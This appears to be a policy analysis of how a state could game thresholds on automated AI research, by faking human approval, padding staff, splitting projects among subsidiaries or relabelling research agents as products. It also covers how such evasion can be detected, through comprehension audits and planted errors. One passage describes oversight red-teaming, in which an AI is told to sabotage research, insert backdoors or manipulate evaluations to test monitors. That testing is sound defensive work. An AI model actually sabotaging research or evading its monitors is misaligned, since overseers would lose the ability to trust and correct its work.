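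A laboratory can also review a sample of its results. Suppose 60 of its 60,000 daily results have a serious flaw, and researchers properly review 2,000 results chosen at random. They have about an 87% chance of catching at least one flawed result that day, so the laboratory would soon learn that something was wrong. On average, though, 58 of the 60 would still go through. Sampling therefore works well for finding a recurring fault but badly for stopping a single disastrous change.

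These points are relevant to whether nominal approval is dangerous, but they don't show that people are directing the research. If the agents are so reliable that nobody needs to read their work, the project may be exactly what an automation threshold is meant to catch, and a state could truthfully make all these points after crossing the threshold. But a rival can't treat light review as proof of bad faith, because companies with nothing to hide also drift into it.

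### Padding the human side

Some metrics count people or their work instead of signatures. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the number of researchers, how they spend their time, and capital share. A state can improve all these figures by adding staff or by keeping people on tasks that no longer matter.

Once agents in the reference project have made 600 of the 1,000 researchers unnecessary, the company could dismiss those 600, hire 600 trainees at $100,000 a year each, and call them researchers. Headcount would still be 1,000, and the trainees would cost $60 million a year against the $600 million saved. The capital share would reveal the change by rising to 75%, above the 70% limit in the earlier example. The company could avoid this by paying each trainee about $333,000, which would bring total salaries to $0.6 billion and the capital share to exactly 70%. Both metrics would then look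 acceptable, and the trainees would cost $200 million a year, the same as 200 idle researchers.

The share of tasks that people do is even easier to pad, because someone has to decide what counts as one task. Suppose the project's list has 60 tasks, of which agents do 50 and people do 10, or 17%. One of the human tasks is writing memos that the agents don't need. If managers divide it into fifteen tasks, one for each subject, the list grows to 74 tasks and the human share rises to 32%, although everyone does the same work as before.

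Padding also defeats a minimum review time. A drafter might respond to the one-minute calculation by requiring thirty minutes of human attention for every result. The state could hire 3,750 clerks at $100,000 each, for $375 million a year, a tenth of what the same number of researchers would cost. The clerks could spend half an hour on each result without being able to tell whether it was right.

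He and colleagues had to rule out a different kind of padding at their company, where engineers could have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The increase when the target was announced was small, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes increased at least as fast as routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. So a public target did not lead to obvious padding there, though missing a productivity goal is a much milder threat than sabotage.

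An assessor could similarly ask whether a state's human research jobs appeared just after the threshold was announced, and whether the staff's tasks are small or routine. He and colleagues concede that none of their checks measures what the added code accomplishes, and these questions wouldn't measure what the extra staff accomplish either. The assessor would also have to find out whether any researcher or agent uses what those staff produce.

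## How to tell real approval from nominal approval

A signature is real approval only if the signer was in a position to refuse. The signer needs information about the work itself beyond the agents' summary, enough understanding to recognise a bad result, time to look for one, and the power to stop the work without a superior overruling them. Some refusals also have to happen, because even excellent agents would be very unlikely to produce 60,000 results a day for a year without one that deserved refusal.

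An approver can meet some of these conditions and not others. A trainee may have a whole morning to review one experiment but be unable to tell whether it is right. A senior scientist may see at once that an experiment is wrong but know that the ministry will push it through anyway. One test is therefore unlikely to catch every kind of nominal approval.

Researchers have not agreed on a standard for meaningful human approval. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) write in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria "remain unclear". The paper, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries, describes two levels of AI capability and the safeguards a company should have in place before reaching each, but it does not define approval.

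A company reaches the first level when losing its AI agents would hurt its software research more than laying off half of its researchers and engineers. By then, its staff should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how the company trains and tests its AI systems and establishes that they are safe. It should also have tools that detect agents misusing large amounts of computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. It reaches the second level when agents could bring AI systems to catastrophic capabilities quickly, say within a year, with relatively little compute and help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills. By then, the company should promptly report emerging catastrophic risks to its home government, and its security should be good enough to stop outsiders, insiders and its own AI systems from stealing its software.

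Of the safeguards Clymer and colleagues propose, the one about understanding bears on approval. They want developers to fully understand how they build their models, and not to rely on AI to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it. A director who reads only the agents' summary would meet neither condition. But the measures they suggest, such as inspecting training data and experimental code for signs of sabotage, don't test whether anyone understands the work. Reports to the home government also don't help a rival if that government is the one gaming the threshold. Clymer and colleagues describe their levels as communication tools, not triggers for action.

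### Token involvement in data protection law

European regulators and courts have already had to distinguish real human involvement from nominal involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing", such as an automatic refusal of an online credit application, if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A company that adds a person to the process can argue that the article no longer applies, so the word "solely" gives companies the same incentive that "fully automated" gives a state.

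In their guidance on the article, the data protection regulators say a company can't avoid it by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without influencing the result, the regulators still count the decision as solely automated. Human oversight has to be more than a token gesture. The person doing it needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The regulators set no minimum time for the review.

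The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) concerned a subtler arrangement, in which the machine and the human belonged to different companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether a person will repay a loan. After receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a lender refused a woman a loan. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

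The Court looked at what banks did with the scores. Banks refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low, so the score played the determining role, and the Court treated its calculation as the decision itself. If the Court had treated the score as mere preparation, companies could have avoided Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another formally make the decision. The bank also could not have explained the score to OQ, because it generally did not have the information.

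By the same reasoning, if a director approves almost everything the agents recommend, an assessor would treat the agents' recommendation as the decision. The Court's reasoning did not depend on whether SCHUFA's scores were accurate, and an automation threshold need not depend on whether the agents are usually right. But Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of how strongly lenders draw on the scores. A rival state has no court that can establish what happens inside a foreign laboratory.

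In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's human review of its decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber had no personal contact with the drivers, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the company called its decision final. Uber argued that it had a human in the loop, but the court found on the facts that the reviews were only symbolic, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. The court also held that Uber could not cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain algorithmic decisions.

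On the same day, the court ruled on a case against Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to WageIndicator, Ola's drivers wanted to know about things including a "fraud probability score", an earning profile and how Ola allocated journeys. The court treated several processes at the two companies as automated decisions, including fraud scoring and the allocation of rides. A state will surely claim secrecy too, and with stronger grounds than Uber had. A threshold could still require the state to explain its approvals, and not count any that it refuses to explain.

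### Time per decision

Time is the easiest condition to check, because a laboratory's software can record when a reviewer opened a result and when they approved it. Suppose each of the 600 results in a director's daily package comes with a 200-word summary. At 250 words a minute, reading the summaries alone would take eight hours. If the log shows that the director approved the package six minutes after opening it, they did not read the summaries.

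Short review times are good evidence that approval is nominal, but long ones don't show that it is real. A reviewer can leave a result open on the screen and go to lunch, and a state can assign clerks to spend whatever time is required. Chan and colleagues propose software that would monitor researchers' screens to classify what they are doing and measure how long they spend reviewing AI output. They concede that it would miss mental effort and any thinking done away from the computer, and that staff may object to the surveillance. Building it would be a modest expense for a large laboratory.

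### Refusals and changes

The record of refusals shows whether approvers use their power to refuse. An assessor should also count requests for changes, because a good reviewer often sends a result back for correction instead of rejecting it.

A state could fake both cheaply. In the reference project, the agents could produce 3,000 worthless results a day for the directors to reject. That would raise the refusal rate to about 5% without delaying any real work. Even if a worthless result used as much agent compute as a real one, the extra accelerators would cost only $30 million a year.

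An assessor can check whether refusals had any effect by tracking what happened to a sample of refused results. A refusal had no effect if the agents resubmitted the result unchanged the next day and it was approved, or if the project never had any use for the result.

It is also useful to track results after they are approved. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies randomly sample AI-generated output and record what kind of human review each item had, what defects turned up later, and when. If reviewed results turn out to be as faulty as unreviewed ones, the reviewers are probably catching little. But if a company sends its riskiest results to human reviewers, equal defect rates would be a success. Chan and colleagues rate this metric as one of the harder ones to collect, partly because people disagree about what counts as a defect in research and some flaws are found only much later.

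### Planted errors

An assessor can test whether approval is real by having results with known flaws added to the review queue. The approvers don't know which results these are, and the assessor counts how many they catch. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers worked this way. The method tests whether approvers understand the work, have time to review it and are willing to refuse approval, all at once.

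The assessor should count only the errors in results that a named person claims to have reviewed. Otherwise a laboratory that openly reviews a small random sample of its output would look negligent, even if its reviewers caught every error in that sample.

Chan and colleagues propose a related exercise called oversight red-teaming. A company instructs an AI system to subvert its research, for example by sabotaging experiments, inserting backdoors or manipulating evaluation results, and measures how often its oversight catches the attempt. This tests the whole oversight system, including automated monitors, so a company could score well even if no person noticed the attempts. To test the human approvers, the assessor would have to keep the monitors' alerts from them or record whether a person or a monitor caught each attempt first.

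Planted errors are also awkward to use in real work. An uncaught error may end up in the next model unless the assessor removes it in time. Chan and colleagues would run their exercise in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the research environment, and they acknowledge that this makes it less realistic. The errors also have to be subtle enough to resemble genuine mistakes. If an expert needs a day to make each one, 100 of them would cost the reference project about $400,000 in salaries.

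The obvious way to cheat is to tell the approvers which results are planted. A laboratory could also have its own agents look for suspicious results and give the approvers a list, so that they appear to have found the errors themselves. The test therefore needs someone outside the laboratory's control to plant the errors and keep a record of them.

### Removing the approver

If approval has an effect, removing it should change the research. The simplest way to test this, which needs no experiment, is for an assessor to compare each package of results the agents submitted with the version the director approved. If the two always match, the signatures change nothing, except that the agents' supervisors may take more care because they expect someone to look.

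An experiment can show whether the changes people make are improvements. Chan and colleagues suggest giving the same research tasks to AI systems alone, to people alone, and to people working with AI. If people working with AI do better, that is evidence that human oversight helps, provided that they spent their time overseeing rather than doing other parts of the task. The outcome also depends on how skilled the people are and on which tasks the experimenters choose, since well-defined tasks favour AI working alone. Running a duplicate of 1% of the reference project's research for a month, without approvers, would use 700 accelerators and cost about $1.2 million.

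A state can design a process that stops when the approver is absent even though the approver adds nothing. For example, if the software won't start any experiment until a director types a password, sending the directors home would halt the project immediately. The assessor has to remove the password requirement as well as the directors and see what the agents do. The password requirement would also defeat the simpler test of whether research would slow if everyone stayed home for a month.

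### Comprehension audits

In a comprehension audit, the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent experts, who test their understanding much as in a thesis defence. Bodkin and colleagues designed the audit for AI companies. It is the most detailed of the proposed tests and the only one with built-in consequences.

The auditors examine what Bodkin and colleagues call a contribution, a unit of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new training recipe or an experiment and its conclusions. A contribution may include hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, however much AI did.

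The auditors need to know the laboratory well to choose what to audit, so they spend weeks learning its systems and have access to its code, plans and allocation of compute. They pick some contributions because they are important or new, some because the figures suggest that people have stopped reading, and some at random. No one may audit a contribution they worked on.

The auditors prepare without telling the team. When they are ready, they notify the laboratory, and the meeting must happen before the team could learn what it doesn't know. If the laboratory misses the deadline, the auditors put the contribution on hold until it meets them. The laboratory proposes who attends, but the auditors check the names against the work records and can call in others or disregard anyone who had no part in the work.

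An audit is harder to fake when the project doesn't know in advance which contributions the auditors will choose. Suppose the reference project's 60,000 daily results make up 100 contributions, and four people need two days each to understand one contribution. To be ready for an audit of any contribution, the project would need 800 people studying the agents' work full time. If it knew which 17 contributions the auditors would choose that quarter, it would need only 136 person-days of work in total.

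The meeting lasts up to about ninety minutes. The team may use software, including AI, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They have to say if an answer rests on something they learned after finishing the work. At least one person must thoroughly understand each important aspect of the design, the code and the process, and the team must be familiar with the findings and how they analysed them. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because this is poorly understood across the industry.

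Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional case they wrote with the help of an AI model. A team's software ranks AI training experiments and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. The team lead explains the design well. When asked how the software treats experiments that stop early, he says it excludes them. A colleague looks at the code and finds that the software fills in the missing scores with the median of the finished runs, so an unfinished experiment could win. Nobody in the room knows whether that has already happened. The team fails, although a person had reviewed every change to the code and all the routine figures looked normal.

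The auditors give one of three grades. A pass may come with optional advice. A conditional pass requires the team to fix a gap in a less important area by a deadline. A single critical gap results in a failure, and the company must then stop releasing anything that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team shows that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release, and the company must also withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Bodkin and colleagues want no penalties for individuals, so that people have less reason to hide what they don't know.

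A scientific mistake does not by itself make a team fail. In a second fictional case, an engineer discards an odd test result for a bad reason but can explain exactly what she did, and her team passes.

### How many audits are enough

Auditors cannot examine everything, so Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits would probably reveal a problem. If a fraction f of contributions would fail, the chance that n audits find at least one failure is:

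**chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

If f is 25%, each audit has a 75% chance of passing, so 17 audits have a greater than 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷).

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

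These figures assume that auditors choose contributions at random and that failures are independent. Failures probably cluster by team, because a team that has stopped reading its agents' work will have stopped for all its contributions. This matters if auditors save effort by checking several contributions from each team. Suppose a quarter of the teams understand nothing they produce and the rest understand everything. Auditing one contribution from each of sixteen random teams would find a failure 99% of the time. Auditing four contributions from each of four random teams would find one only 68% of the time, because it tests just four teams.

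One failed audit is enough to alert a company, but it would be a poor trigger for a response by another state, because a project in which only 5% of contributions would fail still has a 58% chance of at least one failure in 17 audits. Someone judging an automation threshold wants to know whether people understand most of the research or very little of it, and counting failures separates those cases well. If half of all contributions would fail, 17 audits produce five or more failures about 98% of the time, compared with about 0.1% of the time if 5% would fail.

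### What the audits have not shown

Nobody has tried comprehension audits at a frontier laboratory, and Bodkin and colleagues say their grading criteria need refining in practice. They propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, with two full-time auditors. It would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's, not counting the work of giving the auditors access. They want auditors who grade separately to agree at least 90% of the time. If the pilot found no gaps, though, it would be unclear whether the staff understood everything or the audit was too weak to detect the gaps.

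Choosing contributions by risk is also uncertain. Bodkin and colleagues suggest looking at how precisely people instruct the agents, how often they question or inspect the output, how good the documentation is, and how much they comment in review. They have no threshold below which any of these would show that people have lost understanding, and steady figures don't prove that people still have it.

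Coaching is the most likely way to cheat. Short notice limits it, and auditors can ask follow-up questions that a rehearsed answer won't cover, as in the fictional case. A determined laboratory could still employ people to study the agents' work as it appears. They would pass a test of understanding, but the agents would never have to wait for them. In the reference project this would take 800 skilled people, which would be expensive. It would also fail if auditors checked the refusal record, which would show that these people had no influence.

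Audits miss research that the auditors don't know about. Bodkin and colleagues think the need for large amounts of compute limits secret projects, because a laboratory's managers would keep track of anyone using that much. That reassures a company's board, but it is less reassuring about a state, whose managers may be running the secret project.

### When the state chooses the people and the auditors

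Every test so far relies on someone the laboratory doesn't control. Bodkin and colleagues worry that auditors may go easy on a company that pays them or can withdraw their access. Their strongest remedy is a law that requires outside audits and doesn't let the company choose the auditor. No authority can impose such a law on a government, though a government can impose it on its own companies.

| Test | What the state needs to control to fake it |
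|---|---|
| Time per decision | The clock, or enough clerks |
| Refusals and changes | What the agents submit |
| Planted errors | The list of planted errors |
| Removing the approver | The software that waits for approval |
| Comprehension audit | The auditors, or advance knowledge of what they will ask about |

Refusal counts and long review times are weak evidence of real approval when they come from a state that runs the laboratory, because the state controls both from the beginning. Planted errors and removal experiments could work only if outsiders ran them on the laboratory's own systems, which a state would probably refuse to allow.

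A comprehension audit is harder to game if the state chooses who attends but not who audits. The state can send its best scientists, but they still have to explain work that outsiders picked shortly before. The weak point is then the records of who did what, because the state keeps them. The promise not to punish individuals also means little when scientists work for a government with secrets to protect. If the state picks the auditors too, a pass means nothing, because friendly auditors can reveal the questions in advance.

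The rival would want to choose the auditors itself, but the state has a good reason to refuse, because an auditor who can tell whether a team understands its new training method will understand the method too. Experts from a third country would reduce this problem, but few people have the skills, and both governments would have to trust them.

A rival with no access to a project may still be able to estimate how many agents it runs and how many researchers it employs, and so work out the most time people could spend on each result. For the reference project that is eight minutes, so a claim that people carefully reviewed every result for half an hour would be false, whatever the records showed. The calculation is only as accurate as the rival's estimates, and a state can hide agents or exaggerate the number of researchers.

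## Splitting research among contractors and subsidiaries

The eight-minute estimate is for the reference project's 30,000 agents and 1,000 researchers counted as one project. A state can stay under a threshold by dividing them among several organisations, each below the limit, while the agents keep working together.

Suppose a threshold allows each legal entity at most 10,000 research agents. The company that runs the reference project has 30,000, so it sets up three subsidiaries, gives each of them 7,500 and keeps the rest. The four companies use the same model, work on the same code and read one another's results. An inspector who visited all four would find accurate figures, each a quarter below the limit. Together, the companies could add another 10,000 agents without needing a fifth company.

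### Which thresholds splitting defeats

A state can get around a limit on each company, project, site or training run by splitting up its research. If the limit applies to companies, the state can register more of them. If it applies to projects, a ministry can give parts of one programme separate names and budgets. If it applies to sites, the state can spread its accelerators over more buildings, and if it applies to training runs, the state can do many smaller ones.

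How much research a limit on training runs restricts depends on the size of the limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty proposed by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and allow runs of less than 10²² without approval. If each of the reference project's 40,000 accelerators for training and experiments performed 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the project could run about 170 experiments a day just under the lower limit. Training its next large model would still exceed the upper limit, but much of the research leading to that model would not. The proposal therefore also restricts research into AI algorithms.

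Its limit per site is much harder to get around. An unmonitored site could hold no more than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025), so the reference project would need 1,875 sites to run its agents on 30,000 such chips without monitoring. A drafter could also set a very low limit per company, but a limit of 100 agents would catch many ordinary software firms.

Splitting alone doesn't evade a limit on a share. After the reference project dismisses 600 researchers, its capital share is 78%. However the company divides its staff and chips, at least one part will have a share of 78% or more, because the company's share is a weighted average of its parts' shares. To evade the limit, the state has to move some of the spending outside the metric. The treasury could pay for 23,333 of the accelerators through a separate computing company that does no research, which would bring the research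 company's share back to 70%, just as cheap rent did.

### Dividing the research process

The state can also divide the work by stage. Suppose AI agents at one institute propose experiments, agents at a second write the code, agents at a third run it, and agents at a fourth interpret the results and send them back to the first. Every stage is automated, but no institute does fully automated AI research because none of them does every stage.

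A threshold that rated tasks one by one would still rate each institute at level 5 on Epoch AI's scale. Hendrycks's wording is easier to game this way because it requires full automation. Splitting the research would also weaken comprehension audits. If auditors asked staff at the third institute why the project ran an experiment, the staff could truthfully answer that another institute had made that decision. The auditors would need to question people from all four institutes and treat the experiment as one contribution.

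### Subsidiaries, contractors and universities

Subsidiaries are the easiest way to split a project, but also the easiest for an outsider to link back to it, because company registers often show who owns them. A contractor may have no shareholders in common with the project and may have other customers, so an assessor has to work out which of its agents belong to the project. State institutes and most universities have no shareholders to trace.

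New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced AI models, exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research and Empire AI, a research consortium, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. SB 53, California's equivalent, has no such exemption. New York's exemption makes sense for professors with small budgets, but a similar exemption in an automation threshold would let a government move the reference project to a campus to avoid the threshold.

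### What splitting costs

The four companies would need their own managers, accounts and contracts, and would have to coordinate their work. They would also have to move model weights and results between them, which they could do quickly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in about 13 minutes. If each of the 60,000 daily results came with 100 megabytes of code, logs and charts, transferring a day's results over the same connection would take 80 minutes.

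Splitting does far more harm to a single large training run, because its accelerators constantly exchange data. An A100 can exchange 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, almost 500 times what that connection carries. Developers have partly solved this problem. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023. Researchers at Google DeepMind showed in the same year that groups of chips can train separately for hundreds of steps before combining their work, though they tested this on models far smaller than the leading ones.

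Research agents depend much less on fast links, since each can work on its own task. Chan and colleagues expect that many copies of an automated researcher could run in parallel as long as there is compute. But the agents need large experiments. If the state also divided the 40,000 accelerators for training and experiments, a run that needed all of them for one month would take four months on one company's 10,000. The state would keep those accelerators together, since a limit on agents gives it no reason to divide them.

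Weaker security is probably the more serious drawback. Four organisations have more administrators with access to the model than one would, and a university also has students and foreign visitors. A state that wants to keep its lead has to weigh this against the benefit of staying under the threshold.

Suppose, using invented figures, that splitting costs the reference project $58 million for a lost week of progress and $20 million in administration, and that there is a 10% chance a rival notices and acts on it. With $3 billion at stake, the expected cost is about $380 million. Complying honestly means running only 10,000 agents, which would cost $1 billion if it slowed the work by four months a year. Splitting is cheaper as long as the chance that the rival notices and acts is below about 30%.

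### Adding up by ownership

The narrowest remedy is to count organisations with the same owner as one. The United States has recent experience of this with its Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Until 2025, the restrictions automatically covered a listed company's branches but not its "legally distinct" subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in the Federal Register (2025) that listed companies could get around the restrictions by creating new foreign companies. The agency then had to publish another rule to list each new company.

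The affiliates rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed organisations together own at least 50%. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of a company owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another, which the rule covers. Ownership through intermediate companies also counts.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule for a year that November and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) connects this to the US–China trade truce, in which Beijing suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports in return. The agency can bring the rule back without further notice.

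In the meantime, the Commerce Department is adding companies by name again. In November 2026 it listed Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and six linked companies, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). American authorities had been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted AI chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export controls.

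Under an ownership test, the reference project's four companies would be counted together, for a total of 30,000 agents. The parent could avoid this by selling 51% of each subsidiary to a friendly bank while keeping the right to manage them. The affiliates rule wouldn't automatically cover such companies either, because it is based on ownership, not control, though the agency treats large minority stakes and shared board members as warning signs that exporters should investigate.

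Under the rule, exporters who can't find out how much of a customer a listed organisation owns must resolve the question, apply for a licence or find an exception before they ship. An automation threshold could similarly count an organisation as part of a project if the state refused to disclose who owned it.

### Adding up by control

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both cover companies linked by control as well as by ownership. The RAISE Act text published by the New York State Senate defines an affiliate of a person or company as anyone who controls it, is controlled by it, or is controlled by the same party. Both laws put extra duties on a developer of frontier models if it and its affiliates together had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Four companies with revenues of $200 million each would exceed that threshold if one parent controlled them. Selling 51% of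 their shares to a bank would not bring them under it if the parent still ran the companies.

But the laws add up affiliates' revenues, not their research. They cover a developer only if it has trained or started to train a frontier model, meaning one that takes more than 10²⁶ operations to train (DLA Piper, 2025). Two affiliates could each train a separate model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and neither model would be a frontier model. If the second affiliate instead used its operations to develop the first one's model further, New York's law would add the two amounts together, because it counts later modifications along with the original training run. That rule prevents a developer from dividing a run into successive stages to stay under the threshold, but neither law counts agents.

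A test based on control of a company also doesn't suit contractors, because the reference project controls only the work it has ordered, not the contractor's business. Under California's Government Code, as reproduced in Justia's *2019 California Code* (2019), a person who directs or controls the political donations of several organisations has to add them all to their own. An automation threshold could similarly add up all agents whose research the same people direct. If the project's managers chose the tasks for 7,500 of a contractor's agents, the threshold would count those agents but not the ones working for the contractor's other customers.

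### Adding up by shared models and compute

An assessor may not be able to tell who directs the work, but can look for what the organisations share. The United States adopted a version of this test for computing power in November 2026. Suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know a foreign data centre will use them to give companies from China and certain other countries access to a large amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the limit at a total processing performance of 12 million, at one data centre or across "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

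The reference project would need 40 unlinked data centres to run 30,000 agents, each on its own H100, without exceeding this limit. The agents would then have to work separately, which would hinder the project much more than forming companies would. The state would probably argue that sites which exchange results overnight do not share a workload. An automation threshold should therefore count passing on unpublished code, results or model weights as a link.

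The test has to exclude products that anyone can buy, because thousands of unrelated companies use the same commercial AI models and rent chips from the same cloud providers. A drafter could count only the developer's unreleased models and versions derived from them, so that small changes to each company's copy would make no difference. The rule's scope also depends on whether it counts the chips an organisation uses or those it owns. An American rule rescinded in November 2026 counted chips "owned by the entity and all its subsidiary and parent entities", according to the copy on CustomsMobile, an unofficial site. An automation threshold with that wording would exclude rented chips.

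### Adding up by purpose

Tax authorities have long dealt with businesses that divide themselves to stay below a limit. In Britain a business must register for value added tax when its annual taxable sales pass £90,000. A couple who run a pub might claim that one of them sells the drinks and the other runs a separate food business. The Value Added Tax Act 1994 lets the tax authority treat the two as one business if it judges the separation artificial, based on their financial, economic and organisational links.

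Until Parliament removed the condition in 1997, the authority also had to be satisfied that avoiding registration was one of the main reasons for the arrangement. A rival would find it even harder to establish the motives of a foreign government, which could say that it had created four institutes to encourage competition. The rival could more easily show that the institutes opened a month after the threshold took effect, had the same funding source and shared all their results with one another.

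British officials can't backdate a decision to treat separate organizations as one. That would be a bad rule to copy for an automation threshold, because a state could gain several months of automated research before anyone decided that the four institutes were one. The threshold would have to count them together from the day they separated.

| What the assessor adds up | Companies 49% owned | Contractors and universities | Innocent cases it may include |
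|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations with the same majority owner | No | No | Unrelated businesses in one group |
| Organisations under common control | Yes | Usually not | Unrelated businesses in one group |
| Agents whose research the same people direct | Yes | Yes | Genuine joint projects |
| Users of the same unreleased models or results | Yes | Yes | Academic partners, early testers |
| Organisations separated to avoid the threshold | Yes | Yes | Ordinary reorganisations with bad timing |

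### When the state directs organisations it doesn't own

A state can direct companies' research without owning shares in them. A ministry can tell four private companies to pool their results and threaten to withhold loans or licences if they refuse. Under an ownership test, these would count as four unrelated companies with 7,500 agents each. A test of corporate control would probably give the same result, since the ministry appoints none of their managers. Counting the state as an owner wouldn't connect them either, though it would add the agents at a state-owned telephone company to those at a military laboratory.

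A test of whether the state *could* direct the research has the opposite fault, because a government can order almost any company on its territory to do something. If the country had 200 other firms with 500 research agents each, those 100,000 agents would be ten times the limit even without the reference project. Anthropic's agents alone would put the United States over the limit too.

American export controls avoid the question by looking at where a company has its headquarters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) makes clear that a foreign subsidiary needs a licence if its ultimate parent is in China or another listed country. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that the new rule on remote access also covers organisations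 owned or controlled by people or entities in those countries. A Chinese firm with no ties to its government therefore gets the same treatment as a national laboratory. This is tolerable in a trade rule because officials consider licence applications case by case, and a mistake loses somebody a sale. The test has to be narrower if a mistake could lead to the sabotage of a data centre.

A narrower test would be whether the state had used its power to combine the research. Evidence might include an order to share results, or funding conditional on sharing them. Most of that evidence would be in government files that the rival cannot see. The rival might still notice engineers moving between supposedly competing companies, or a new training method appearing at all four in the same week, although real competitors also hire one another's staff and copy one another's ideas.

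The drafter could instead set one limit for all the research agents in a country. Dividing them among domestic organisations would then not lower the count, and the rival wouldn't need to prove who directed whom. But the limit would have to leave room for ordinary companies. If it were 150,000 and the 200 other firms used 100,000, the reference project could grow from 30,000 agents to 50,000 without crossing it. Any agents it ran abroad would not count.

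## Labelling research agents as products

A limit on research agents, for a company or a country, covers only the agents that count as doing research. A state can therefore lower the count by recording some of its agents as part of a commercial product, without dividing its laboratory.

### Why research and products are hard to separate

AI companies do research with the same models they sell. Anthropic sells its coding agent, Claude Code, to the public, and its own engineers write code with it. Google DeepMind built its coding agent, AlphaEvolve, on Google's Gemini models. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes the company's claim that AlphaEvolve made Google's data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models AlphaEvolve runs on.

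The chips are interchangeable too. If customers send fewer requests at night, a company can run research agents on the idle chips until morning. An accountant would have to assign each chip to research or products hour by hour.

A state that relabels research as product work therefore already has a real product and real customers, and only has to exaggerate how much of the work is for those customers.

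### Ways to relabel research

A laboratory can make its research agents look like a product by buying its own service. One affiliate could sell access to the model, and another could sign up as a customer and run 20,000 research agents through an ordinary commercial account. A test of common control would link the two companies but would not show what the agents were doing, so the group could still report the chips running them as serving customers.

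Buying the service also lowers the capital share. Once agents replace 600 of the reference project's researchers, compute makes up $1.4 billion of the remaining $1.8 billion research budget, or 78%. The 20,000 accelerators cost $400 million of that. If the company records the $400 million as software subscriptions, compute falls to $1 billion and the share drops to 56%.

A company could also label the agents' work customer support, testing or quality assurance. Testing is the easiest of these to defend, because companies do test models before selling them, and researchers also use the results to find weaknesses to train away in the next model. An agent labelled as customer support may read complaints but also write better answers for the company to use as training examples, which the label doesn't cover.

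A laboratory can also call research on its next model "product improvement". This label could cover nearly everything a commercial laboratory does, and it is hard to dispute because the next model will be a product.

Finally, the laboratory can release a model in name only. Some definitions of internal use cover only models that nobody outside the company can use. Meta's definition, which Pistillo quotes, covers "models that are exclusively available to Meta personnel". If a threshold copied that wording, a laboratory could sell access to its best model to three friendly firms, at a price nobody else would pay, and the model would no longer count as internal. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by requiring large developers to manage catastrophic risk from "the internal use of [their] frontier models", whether or not anyone else uses them.

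### Relabelling 20,000 agents

Suppose a threshold lets a company use at most 20% of its accelerators for research agents. The reference project uses 30%, running 30,000 agents on one accelerator each, so it relabels 20,000 of the agents as products.

| Recorded use | Accelerators before | Accelerators after |
|---|---|---|
| Research agents | 30,000 (30%) | 10,000 (10%) |
| Training and experiments | 40,000 (40%) | 40,000 (40%) |
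| Customers | 30,000 (30%) | 50,000 (50%) |

Relabelled agents do the same work on the same chips, so the project loses no progress and pays only for the staff who rewrite the records.

A rival who believed the new figures would also overestimate how carefully people review the research. Ten thousand agents would produce 20,000 results a day, so the 1,000 researchers would appear to have up to 24 minutes to review each one, when they really have eight.

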